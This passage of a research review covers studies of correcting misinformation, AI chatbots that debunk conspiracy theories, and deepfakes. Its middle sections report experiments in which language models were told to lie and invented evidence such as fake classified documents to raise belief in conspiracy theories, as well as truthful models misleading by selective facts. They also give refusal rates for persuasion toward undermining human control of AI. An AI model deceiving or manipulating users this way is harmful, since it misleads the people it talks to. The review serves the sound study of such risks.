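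The average also depends on which comparisons researchers made. Only 28 per cent of the experiments reported both effects, while 45 per cent reported only the correction effect and 27 per cent only the persistence effect. For example, the correction that removes half the harm scored zero in the table. If three studies measured its correction effect and one measured its persistence effect, the equally weighted average would instead be (1 + 1 + 1 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5.

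Chan and Albarracín defended the pooling in a reply that appeared the same day as the critique. They wanted to measure the success of a correction against the influence of the original falsehood, and using both kinds of study gave them more data on what makes corrections more or less effective. They also found signs of publication bias in both sets of results, perhaps because researchers who study corrections leave failures unpublished, while those who study persistence leave out cases where little persisted. The pooled results looked more balanced.

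On average, corrections of science claims still reduce belief by a modest amount. The reply gives the correction effect separately as d = 0.39, with a confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.50. If beliefs follow a bell curve, a typical person who saw a correction believed the false claim less strongly than about 65 per cent of people who saw none. Publication bias may have inflated the figure, and it is well below the effects of more than 1 SD that an earlier meta-analysis by Chan and colleagues found for corrections in general.

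The two sides also disagree about how much the null result has misled people. Butler and colleagues estimated that 35 per cent of the papers citing the meta-analysis used it as evidence that corrections have little or no effect. Chan and Albarracín rechecked the same 52 papers and counted six that did, or about 12 per cent.

### Where hardening may still occur

Almost all these experiments showed people the contrary evidence. In ordinary life people choose much of what they read, so a partisan's views can harden through reading agreeable claims, without any reaction against disagreeable ones. Nyhan cites a study of web browsing before the 2016 American election. Fact-checkers had examined some articles from untrustworthy sites, but only 3 per cent of the people who read one of those articles also read the fact-check. Americans with the most conservative information diets got about a fifth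 of their news from untrustworthy sites, while everyone else got hardly any from them.

Party leaders can also undo a correction by repeating a false claim. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States. By 2012 that belief had returned to its earlier level, although the certificate was about as conclusive as evidence in politics can be. Nyhan attributes such reversals to the effects of corrections fading while politicians and friendly media keep repeating the false claim. A leader's endorsement can even push the two parties' supporters in opposite directions on a policy. Guess and Coppock distinguish this pattern from backfire because people are reacting to who supports the policy.

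The clearest sign that people can harden against an argument itself comes from *Confronting core issues*, which asked participants for their most deeply held political position and then used GPT-3, an early large language model, to write an argument against it for each person. Attitudes hardened only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic. Standard studies of backfire would have missed this because they give everyone the same topics and usually correct people politely.

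## Whether real counter-evidence moves conspiracy believers

Conspiracy theories ought to be the hardest test of whether people follow evidence, because a believer can treat almost any contrary document as the conspirators' own work. For years, the leading explanation for these beliefs was that they meet psychological needs, such as a need for certainty, security or control, or a wish to feel unique. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) note in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* that, on this view, believers at some level want to believe, so facts should be almost useless until their needs or their sense of identity change.

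The results of earlier debunking attempts seemed to support the idea that facts are the wrong way to change conspiracy beliefs. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, a meta-analysis of experiments with 27,996 people, combined 273 estimates of how various interventions affected such beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand give the average effect as 0.16 SD, which would leave a typical treated person less convinced than about 56 per cent of untreated people. But Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, reports that fact-checking and alternative explanations were among the more successful approaches, which counts somewhat against that idea.

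Counter-evidence may also have had weak results because it didn't address each believer's particular reasons. Two people can both think NASA faked the moon landings, one because the flag seems to wave and the other because the photographs show no stars. A leaflet about the flag gives the second person no reason to reconsider. A large language model can write a separate reply to each of them.

### A reply to each believer's own evidence

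Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested this in two experiments with American adults. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had persuaded them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each account into one sentence, and the participant rated from 0 to 100 how likely that sentence was to be true. The analysis left out people who named no conspiracy theory or rated theirs below 50.

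Participants were then randomly assigned to a conversation. In the first experiment, 60 per cent had a debunking dialogue, in which the model argued against their theory. The model was given the participant's account and rating, and was instructed to persuade them. The other 40 per cent talked to the model about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats are better than dogs. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. After three rounds, which took a little over eight minutes on average, they rated the same sentence again.

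| Result | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Extra fall in belief, compared with control | 16.8 points | 12.3 points |
| The same effect in SD | 1.15 | 0.79 |
| Fall as a share of starting belief, debunking dialogue | 21% | 19% |
| Fall as a share of starting belief, control | 1% | 3% |

The widely reported "20 per cent" reduction is relative to starting belief, so someone who started at 80 would fall to 64, not 60. In the first experiment, 27 per cent of people who had the debunking dialogue ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 per cent of the control group.

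The researchers contacted the first experiment's participants again after ten days and after two months, and found no detectable return towards the old belief. About 14 per cent did not complete the follow-up. If all of them had returned to their original level of belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. Average belief in 15 popular conspiracy theories, most of them unrelated to the conversation, also fell by 3 points, and was still 2.5 points down two months later.

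A model that argues well could also talk people out of true beliefs. A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims from a sample of the conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading. About one participant in a hundred had named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief did not reliably fall, and the difference from participants who named false theories was statistically clear, but the group was small.

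The effect was smaller among the people to whom the theory mattered most, but it did not vanish, although it should have if beliefs serve needs. People who gave their theory the highest rating for importance to their worldview lowered their belief by 5.8 points more than the control group (confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4). Those in the top tenth for general conspiracy belief moved by 9.1 points. Belief in theories about fraud in the 2020 presidential election fell by 10.6 points, and belief in theories about Covid-19 by 11.8. Commitment therefore seems to weaken the effect of counter-evidence, as the older view would predict, but much less than that view implied.

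### The correction to the 2024 study

The figures so far come from the original paper, which later turned out to contain errors. In June 2026 *Science*, which had published the paper, issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of a problem while the editors investigate. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the analysis code had not applied the screening criteria as the paper described, and that a mistake in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand sent the journal a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

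*Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, posted in September 2026, contains the corrected data. The screened samples are now 748 people in the first experiment, down from 774, and 1,346 in the second. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 gave ratings both before and after the conversation and are in the primary analyses. The accompanying summary still reports a fall in belief of about 20 per cent that lasted two months.

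New experiments are more reassuring than a reanalysis, because a coding error in one dataset cannot affect another. Brendan Nyhan said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. The original team has also repeated the study with new participants while trying to find out why the debunking works.

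### Which part of the conversation changes minds

The dialogue might have persuaded people because it offered facts, but also because it was long, polite and personal, or because it came from a machine that some people might consider neutral. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed or altered these features one at a time. They randomly assigned believers to eight versions of the procedure and analysed results for 1,290 people.

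| Version | What changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Close copy of the 2024 dialogue | 10.9 |
| Just-the-Facts | The model informs without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| Concise | The model's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| Adversarial | The instructions call the exchange a debate | 11.9 |
| Overt | Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
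| Abstracted Summary | The sentence people rate leaves out their own evidence | 13.3 |
| Belief-First Rating | People rate their belief before setting out their evidence in detail | 10.3 |
| No Facts | The model tries to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the No Facts version did clearly worse than the baseline. Participants in that version still read that the theory was false, but the model's replies relied more on stories and on the harm that conspiracy beliefs do to others. If the dialogue had worked by making believers feel understood, removing the evidence should have reduced the effect less. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, which is more than half of the baseline effect, so length or tone may still contribute a little.

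The comparison also helps address the old worry that participants in such experiments lower their ratings to please the researchers. People in the Overt version knew what the AI was trying to do, yet their ratings fell no further than the others'. People in the No Facts version could guess just as easily which answer the researchers hoped for, because the AI had told them their theory was false. If politeness alone had lowered the ratings, theirs should have fallen by about 11 points too.

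A second experiment, with 903 people and the newer model GPT-5.2, tested whether the conversation was necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full dialogue, 11.8 after a single written message tailored to the participant's account, and 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated subject. The single message had an estimated 79 per cent of the dialogue's effect, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 100 per cent. The small fall in the control group matters because the study admitted only people who had rated their theory at 50 or above, and some of them would have given a lower answer the second time whatever they had read.

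Deference to machines does not seem to explain the effect either. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment in which 955 people had the same kind of dialogue, but only some believed a human was writing. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that people changed their minds whether they thought their partner was a person or a machine. In a pooled analysis of three experiments in *Just the Facts*, people who trusted AI more moved further, but those well below average in trust still moved by 10.7 points.

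Facts may not be the only way to weaken conspiracy beliefs. *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* describes a chatbot that a different team built to prompt believers to reflect on the uncertainties in their own theory. Their conviction weakened after they used it.

The No Facts result doesn't prove that people respond to truth, either. Few participants could have checked the model's claims in eight minutes, so they were responding to material that looked like good evidence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that models allowed to lie could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it.

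### Prejudice, party and breaking news

Someone who suspects a UFO cover-up may have little at stake in whether it happened. Other conspiracy theories express hostility to a group or loyalty to a party. If identity protects beliefs, counter-evidence should do less to weaken belief in these theories.

One experiment recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Some discussed the theory with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model instructed to debunk it, and the rest were in one of two control groups. The dialogue substantially reduced belief in the theories, and people who had started out unfavourable towards Jews became more favourable. Correcting Trump's crime claims had no such effect on feelings.

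Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026, *Dialogues on Democracy*) ran two experiments before the 2024 election with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. One version of the AI tailored its information to the participant's claim, and another tailored its arguments to the participant's values. Both lowered confidence in the claim more than an unrelated conversation or a bare statement that the claim was wrong. Appealing to values had no detectable advantage over giving information.

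Denial fell most among the strongest deniers, which seems to be the reverse of what motivated reasoning predicts. However, people at the top of a scale have the most room to come down and tend to give less extreme answers the second time, so the pattern is informative only to the extent that the fall exceeds that among equally strong deniers in the control group.

There is little evidence to cite against a theory about something that happened last week. For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited people within days of two shootings. The participants included 472 people with conspiratorial views about the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and 1,042 with such views about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Half talked to a Google Gemini model instructed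 to debunk their theory, a quarter read a list of 15 checked facts about the event, and a quarter debated cats and dogs.

The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 7.0 points after the Trump shooting and 7.5 after Kirk's killing, compared with a conversation about pets. Both effects were a little under 0.4 SD, smaller than in the 2024 study. Republicans believed the theories more strongly to begin with, but the dialogue's effect did not differ reliably between the parties.

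The list of facts had very little effect. The dialogue beat it by 5.6 and 6.5 points, which means that reading the list lowered people's belief in their own theory by only about a point more than arguing about pets did. Together with the success of a single tailored message in *Just the Facts*, this suggests that facts work when they address a person's own reasons for believing. The comparison is imperfect because the list also contained no argument. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the model relied less on evidence and more on urging caution, recommending credible sources and asking people what would support or challenge their suspicions.

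In 34 of the Kirk conversations, the model produced the false claim that Kirk had not been murdered. Excluding those conversations made no real difference to the immediate results. After the Trump shooting, 32 people quit during the debunking dialogue, compared with three in the pet conversation and none who read the list. The researchers assumed that the beliefs of everyone who quit had not changed. Under less favorable assumptions about these people, the dialogue still lowered belief in people's own theories more than the pet conversation did, but its advantage over the list became uncertain.

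The later effects are mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump, a gunman hid on his property, and the researchers surveyed 270 of the original believers about that incident. Those who had gone through the debunking dialogue had about half the odds of saying that the truth would stay hidden from most people. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked about a shooting and arson attack at a church in Michigan, and the earlier dialogue had made no difference to belief in conspiracy theories about it. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower after the dialogue, but when the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up, the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant. The Kirk study deserves more weight because it was larger and the team had registered its analysis in advance.

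Costello, Rabb and colleagues argue that nobody would still be trying to please a researcher after a month or two. This is reasonable, but it supports their case only to the extent that the later effects are real. The two-month result in the 2024 study is stronger support because it concerned the same theory that people had discussed.

### How much belief remains

Even after a successful debunking dialogue, most believers still believe their theory. In *Just the Facts*, average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6 in the first experiment and from 80.5 to 65.9 in the second. Among people in the second experiment who began above the midpoint, 23 per cent finished below it, compared with 1.5 per cent of the control group. The other 77 per cent had not come to think their theory false, though some were less sure of it.

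The odds form of Bayes' rule gives a sense of how much weight people gave the arguments. If the averages belonged to one person, that person's odds would have fallen from about 4.1 to about 1.9:

1.9 ÷ 4.1 ≈ 0.47

An unbiased reader would respond this way to evidence that is about twice as likely to turn up if the theory is false as if it is true. For theories that investigators have examined for decades, this response is too cautious. It may still be reasonable for someone who has spent eight minutes with a chatbot and thinks official sources lie.

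Few people's beliefs changed by the average amount, however. In the baseline version of the first experiment, the standard deviation of belief ratings grew from 15.6 points before the dialogue to 24.6 after it, because some people abandoned their theory while others barely changed their minds. People who thought the counter-arguments they had heard before were weak changed their beliefs less than others. Having friends and relatives who shared the theory did not clearly reduce the effect. Among the quarter of participants with the most such friends and relatives, belief still fell by 7.3 points more than in the control group.

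Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, read transcripts of the 2024 conversations to study the participants whose beliefs didn't change. They found that resistance was central among those most invested in their theory. Some thought the model naive for trusting government sources. Others lost patience, and one wrote, "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses." Wardle and colleagues warn that such people may have left with stronger beliefs, and that bad experiences could put them off AI in general.

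Complaints are weak evidence about belief, as with Kunda's coffee drinkers. Average ratings fell even among the people who cared most, though the beliefs of a few of them could still have hardened.

Wardle and colleagues also object that a rating given on a screen minutes later is a weak measure of persuasion, which they say should include lasting changes in what people do and where they look for information. The two-month follow-up partly addresses this objection, but the 2024 study measured only stated intentions, not behaviour. People said they would be more likely to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory. Their willingness to join a protest in support of it was low to begin with and did not clearly fall.

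The participants were also people who take surveys for money. Costello, Pennycook and Rand repeated the experiment with a less attentive pool of respondents, and belief fell by 11 points, or 0.53 SD, so the result does not depend on unusually attentive participants. They acknowledge that nobody has shown the same effect in people who take part in conspiracy groups or events, and that many entrenched believers would never choose to talk to such a chatbot.

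### Obama's birth certificate

Barack Obama's release of his long-form birth certificate in April 2011 was a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that let them compare people's beliefs before and after. It answers some of these objections because the news reached people who were not in a study and had no researcher to please. As the previous section described, belief that Obama was born in the United States rose after the release but had fallen back by 2012.

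Polls before and after an event have no control group, so the birth certificate may not have caused all of the initial rise. American forces killed Osama bin Laden less than a week after its release, and some people may have answered more favorably because they had just begun to like Obama more. The certificate was also the same for everyone, like the list of facts about the Trump shooting. It gave little reason to reconsider to doubters who already suspected that officials would forge one, since they would have expected to see a certificate whether or not Obama was born in Hawaii.

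The reversal raises the question of how long AI debunking lasts. Politicians kept repeating the claim about Obama's birthplace, whereas many of the theories in the 2024 study were decades old and no party was campaigning for them. People who gave up one of those theories may have heard little afterwards to revive their belief. If prominent politicians keep repeating a theory, a two-month follow-up could miss a relapse that takes most of a year.

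## Whether invented evidence can create conspiracy beliefs

The debunking experiments left open whether people would respond just as readily to evidence that an AI had made up. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* by having an AI argue both for and against conspiracy theories. The version posted in January 2026 has three experiments on 2,724 Americans. The July version, titled *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, has four experiments, 3,996 participants and several frontier models, the most capable that AI companies offer.

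### The same conversation in reverse

Participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. After a language model checked that the description expressed real doubt, they rated their confidence that the theory was true from 0 to 100. The analysis included only people whose ratings were between 25 and 75. The researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue against the theory (debunking) or for it, which they call "bunking". Participants could send up to ten messages before rating the theory again.

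The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards and with instructions that allowed it to lie and invent evidence. In the January version of the paper, belief rose by 13.7 points (13.6 in the July version) among people who heard the case for their theory and fell by 12.1 points among people who heard the case against it. The difference between the rise and the fall could easily be due to chance.

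One participant was initially 49 per cent confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. The model cited what it said were classified documents and laboratory tests that had found metals in the air. After the conversation, the participant was 99 per cent confident and wrote that "everyone needs to stand up and help with change". This conversation is the paper's main example, but a 50-point rise was far from typical.

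Results varied by topic. Belief in Covid-19 theories rose by 20.5 points when the AI argued for them and fell by 17.5 when it argued against them. Belief in election manipulation theories rose by 13.6 points, but debunking lowered it by only 5.6, which was not distinguishable from zero with only 56 people in the two groups combined.

These three experiments had no group that talked to the AI about something neutral. The gap of about 26 points between the two groups is reliable because participants were randomly assigned, but it is less certain how much of it came from belief rising in one group and how much from belief falling in the other. If ratings would have drifted up by a point anyway, the true effects would be a rise of 12.7 points and a fall of 13.1, making debunking slightly more effective.

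The 13.7-point rise equals 1.18 standard deviations, a figure that is so large because the study admitted only people in the middle of the scale, whose starting answers had an SD of about 11.6 points. The same rise would be much smaller in SDs in a population that also included convinced believers and firm disbelievers.

Large changes toward disbelief were more common than large changes toward belief. Debunking lowered belief by 40 points or more in 16 per cent of participants, while promotion raised it by that much in 8 per cent in the January version and 7 per cent in the July one. Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage when people change their minds completely, though they want more research before relying on this. The scale may explain some of the difference. Only people who start at 60 or below can rise by 40 points, and only those who start at 40 or above can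 fall by that much. The debunking group started at 55 on average, so it probably had more people with room for a big fall than a big rise.

Participants gave little sign of noticing that the AI was misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated the conspiracy-promoting AI's arguments as stronger than the debunking AI's (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5), said it gave them more new information, and found it more collaborative. They rated the two as about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading one. This may be partly because people had picked theories they half believed, so only the promoting AI was agreeing with them.

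Someone who moves from 50 to 63.7 has treated the AI's case as about 1.75 times as likely to be made if the conspiracy is real as if it isn't. But the AI had instructions to make that case whether or not the conspiracy was real, so a listener who knew this should have used a ratio much closer to 1, apart from any facts they could check.

### Creating a belief is different from hardening one

The analysis included only undecided people because believers and sceptics differ in many ways besides their beliefs. Comparing promotion among sceptics with debunking among believers would have mixed up those differences with the effect of the arguments. The results show that a conversation can turn "maybe" into "probably", which is enough to count as creating a belief in some cases and strengthening one in others. But because of the restriction, the study can't show that an AI converts firm opponents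 of the theory, and it doesn't directly test whether evidence that supports the theory hardens the belief of people who are already sure of it.

Participants also chose the theory. A propagandist usually wants people to believe a specific claim, such as that a named senator took a bribe, and many of the people reached will have no half-formed suspicion for an AI to build on. However, many campaigns look for an undecided audience.

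Agreement with other conspiracy theories that nobody had mentioned also shifted somewhat, rising after promotion and falling after debunking. This is the study's closest evidence of a change in general outlook, but the researchers measured it minutes after the conversation.

### Invented facts and selected facts

A model with permission to lie turned out to be accurate most of the time. The researchers had a separate AI model, connected to a search engine, score 95,705 claims from 0 (completely false) to 100 (completely true). The January figures for the three experiments are:

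| Model | People | Rise after promotion | Fall after debunking | Accuracy, promoting | Accuracy, debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 1,092 | 13.7 | 12.1 | 70 | 79 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | 11.9 | 12.9 | 77 | 89 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only true information | 818 | 4.8 | 11.2 | 90 | 91 |

Even without safeguards, only about a fifth of the promoting model's claims scored below 40. A tenth of the debunking model's claims also scored that low, perhaps because it too was allowed to invent evidence.

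Telling the model to be truthful cut the rise in conspiracy belief from 11.9 points to 4.8 and left debunking about as effective as before. It also raised the accuracy of the model's claims when it promoted conspiracies from 77 to 90, so the model could have avoided many of its earlier false claims.

The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15 per cent of the conversations, the model didn't do its job. Costello and colleagues read 60 of these and found that it often began by supporting the theory and then argued against it as the accurate facts piled up. Belief in that 15 per cent of conversations fell by 14.4 points. For the overall average to be a rise of 4.8, the other conversations must have produced a rise of about 8:

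(0.854 × 8.1) − (0.146 × 14.4) ≈ 4.8

Roughly half of the drop from 11.9 to 4.8 came from conversations in which the model failed to promote the theory, and the rest from weaker persuasion in the other conversations. When the researchers limited the comparison to theories the model would argue both for and against, promotion still moved people 3.2 points less than debunking did.

Even a model that told the truth produced a substantial rise of 8 points. The researchers attribute this to paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. For example, a model can list many suspicious details about the Kennedy assassination and leave out the ordinary explanation for each without saying anything false. A fact-checker who checks each claim separately will therefore find little to flag.

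Other evidence in the study suggests that invention mattered less than the effect of the truth instruction implies. In the most accurate quarter of the promoting conversations, belief rose by 13.4 points with the unguarded model, almost the same as that model's overall average, and by 9.7 points with the standard model. But accuracy was not randomly assigned. Some theories come with many true and suggestive facts, so an AI can argue for them with less invention. For a theory without such facts, invention may be the only way to make a case, and the truth instruction would then matter a great deal.

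On either reading, promoting conspiracy beliefs seems to rely on the same responsiveness to evidence that Costello and colleagues found behind debunking in *Just the Facts*. Whether that responsiveness protects people or leaves them exposed depends on whether the person writing the AI's instructions wants them to know the truth.

### Models that refuse

OpenAI's standard safeguards made no detectable difference in the January experiments. GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories as readily with them as without them, and about as effectively. In the July version, a newer model, GPT-5.2, refused to do so almost every time.

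How often AI models refuse to argue for conspiracy theories varies a good deal between companies and releases. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would try to persuade a user when told to, but did not measure whether anyone believed them. In August 2025, the leading models they tested almost never refused to argue for a conspiracy theory. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 refused 15 to 20 per cent of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, including those on far more dangerous subjects that its predecessor had refused more often.

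The jump from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 may reflect a change in the model, a difference in how the two teams worded their requests, or both. Kowal and colleagues found that the rate at which Gemini Pro models attempted harmful persuasion rose and fell over a year with no clear trend, so refusal may not improve with each release.

A refusal also stops only the person using that model. Someone with access to an older model, or one without safeguards, could still run the conversations from the first experiment. The truth instruction and the refusals therefore mainly help keep casual customers from using companies' own products this way. Costello and colleagues describe their truth instruction as a proof of concept and say it would not stop a determined abuser.

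Chatbots that nobody has instructed to mislead perform much better. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) reported on a test in which NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked popular chatbots questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat falsehoods uncritically, though the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

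### Taking the belief back

Everyone who had talked to a conspiracy-promoting AI then learned that it had misled them. A second AI with the full transcript corrected each false claim. In the January version, belief ended 5.8 points below its starting level in the first experiment and 3.2 points below in the second.

The study therefore found no sign that beliefs created by AI resist correction. But the conditions for correction were close to ideal. Every participant received the correction within minutes, it addressed the specific claims they had heard, and it included the researchers' admission that they had deceived them. Some participants may have lowered their ratings out of embarrassment. The researchers also had to correct everyone straight away, so the study can't show how long the belief would have lasted without a correction.

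People who had only a debunking dialogue finished 12.1 points below their starting level in the first experiment and 12.9 below in the second. People who heard the false case and then its correction finished about 6 and 10 points higher than that group. The false case may have had some lasting effect. But the correction was designed to rebut what one AI had said, not the whole theory, so it may have been a weaker argument against the theory.

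The July version also reports that talking people into a theory raised their private belief in it more than their willingness to post about it. A likely reason is that sharing fake news hurts people's reputations, which Altay, Hacquin and Mercier argued in 2022 is why few people do it. Willingness to post is only a survey answer, although Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand found in 2020 that such answers about political news correlate with what people share on Twitter. If the gap holds outside the laboratory, a campaign can't count on the people it persuades to spread the theory, and has to reach most of its targets itself.

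### Films and articles before AI

Researchers showed long before chatbots that a one-sided account can move people towards a conspiracy theory. The best-known early case is Oliver Stone's 1991 film *JFK*, which presents President Kennedy's assassination as a plot. In a 1995 study, Butler, Koopman and Zimbardo found that the film affected viewers' beliefs about the assassination. *Moving Pictures?*, a later study of films and political attitudes, reports that the film also substantially reduced viewers' intentions to vote and to donate to political campaigns. The political scientist Robins cites the same research but argues that films mostly strengthen and exaggerate what people already think.

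Fiction that viewers recognise as fiction seems to have a much weaker effect. In *These Are Just Stories, Mulder*, Nera, Pantazi and Klein (2018) showed people an episode of *The X-Files* involving hidden alien technology, murdered witnesses and a plot for world domination. People questioned about conspiracies afterwards were no more inclined to believe in them than those questioned beforehand. Across two studies with 244 participants, the evidence for no effect was about 20 times stronger than the evidence for a rise in belief. *Leave the world(view) behind, but keep the words*, a 2026 study of a film, also found no difference between people questioned before and after watching.

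Nera and colleagues point out that Stone presented *JFK* as the product of rigorous journalistic inquiry, while *The X-Files* was obviously entertainment and offered few arguments that applied to the real world. Nobody has tested this explanation by presenting the same film as journalism to some viewers and as entertainment to others, but it fits the AI results, in which the persuasive material was presented as information.

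A written article can have the same effect. For *The Effects of Anti-Vaccine Conspiracy Theories on Vaccination Intentions*, Jolley and Douglas (2014) wrote one article claiming that the vaccine industry hides the harm vaccines cause, and another refuting such claims. They randomly assigned Americans to read one article or neither, and analysed answers from 188 people.

| Average on a seven-point scale | Conspiracy article | No article | Refuting article |
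|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in vaccine conspiracy theories | 4.11 | 3.56 | 2.93 |
| Intention to vaccinate an imaginary child | 4.87 | 5.47 | 5.69 |

The conspiracy article raised belief by 0.55 points, or about 0.4 SD, and the refutation lowered it by 0.63. The AI experiments twelve years later also showed effects of similar size in both directions. The conspiracy article also reduced willingness to vaccinate, but the small rise in willingness after the refutation could have been chance.

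The exact effect sizes may be unreliable. Jolley and Douglas excluded people who failed attention checks or read too fast, which removed 26 of the 86 people in the conspiracy group but only 13 of the 79 in the group with no article. If some people skimmed the conspiracy article because they thought it was rubbish, excluding them would have left the more receptive readers. The child and the disease were also imaginary, so a parent risked nothing by either answer.

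The article's effect was about 9 per cent of the full scale, and the unguarded AI's was about 14 per cent. The comparison is rough because the two studies differ in subject and audience, but it suggests that the effect of a conversation is only moderately larger than that of a single page of invented claims.

The older experiments also suggest that conspiracy theories can discourage action. In Jolley and Douglas (2014), *The social consequences of conspiracism*, people who read material supporting theories about the death of Princess Diana and similar events were less inclined to take part in politics than people who read a refutation. Theories about climate change made readers less willing to cut their carbon footprint, which Jolley and Douglas attributed partly to a feeling of powerlessness. The participant who finished the chemtrail conversation at 99 per cent wanted everyone to stand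 up and demand change, but in these experiments, as after *JFK*, people more commonly expected to do less.

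## Whether fake video persuades more than fake text, and whom it moves

Most of the fabricated evidence described so far was text. Fears about deepfakes rest on the idea that people trust video more than text because video looks more like the real world, a mental shortcut researchers call the realism heuristic. If this shortcut is powerful, a forged clip should change more minds than a forged article making the same claim.

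In the spring of 2021, Wittenberg and colleagues tested whether video persuades more than text by comparing genuine clips, transcripts and no message. Each of the 7,609 participants saw a few messages from a pool of 48 political advertisements and 24 widely watched YouTube clips about Covid-19. The transcripts also described the visuals.

| Effect in SD | Political advertisements | Covid-19 clips |
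|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened, video against transcript | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the message, video against transcript | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Agreement with the message, transcript against nothing | 0.07 | 0.14 |

If the answers follow a bell curve, a typical viewer of an advertisement was more certain that the event had happened than about 60 per cent of readers were. Video had a smaller effect on agreement, with a typical viewer agreeing with the message more than about 53 per cent of readers did. Across the 72 clips, video's largest advantage in agreement was smaller than its smallest advantage in belief. Party, age and political knowledge made no consistent difference.

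Comparing video with a transcript may overstate video's advantage, because a transcript is duller than the article a propagandist would write. It may also understate video's effect in a scandal. The clips were mostly arguments about policies and public health, where people can believe a clip is real and still disagree with it. Someone who believes that a clip shows a senator taking a bribe would find it much harder to keep thinking well of the senator.

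### A scandal that never happened

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger tested video with an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, who had run for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination. They created it with industry partners and a professional actor. They ran two experiments in autumn 2020 with a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*.

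In the first experiment, participants scrolled through a Facebook-like feed of real stories about the primary candidates. Some feeds also contained the Warren scandal, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a written story or a skit by an impersonator. Others contained a campaign attack advertisement or no extra item.

The deepfake video deceived 42 per cent of the people who saw it, the audio 44 per cent and the text 42 per cent. The video made people feel worse about Warren, but not detectably more so than the audio, the text or the attack advertisement did. People aged 65 and over reacted more negatively to the fake news than younger people, though they were just as good at spotting it. Knowing a lot about politics didn't help people spot it.

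A written story was enough to convince two people in five that an invented scandal was real. This is hard to square with the transcript experiment. An advantage of 0.26 SD would have raised the video's deception rate from 42 per cent to roughly 52, a difference that should have been detectable in a sample of this size. One possible reason is that Wittenberg and colleagues used real footage, while small flaws in a deepfake may cancel the advantage of video. Another is that a news story persuades more than a transcript does.

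In the second experiment, the same people judged whether each of eight news videos was real or fake. Only 21 per cent recognised a short deepfake of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about an opponent's tax plan, while 89 per cent recognised one of Donald Trump announcing his resignation before the election. The videos also differed in quality, but Lucas attributes much of the pattern to content, with more controversial events making the clips less credible. Viewers could judge the resignation clip fake without noticing any flaw in the picture, because a real resignation would have led every news programme.

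Partisanship affected people's judgments of the genuine clips more than their judgments of the deepfakes. Half of Republicans believed a real recording of Barack Obama hinting at a post-election deal with the Russian president, compared with 20 per cent of Democrats. 81 per cent of Republicans and 58 per cent of Democrats recognised that a clip of Trump urging Americans to take care during the pandemic was authentic. Lucas calls this partisan motivated reasoning, though different prior beliefs about Obama and Trump could produce the same split.

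### Where video did more harm

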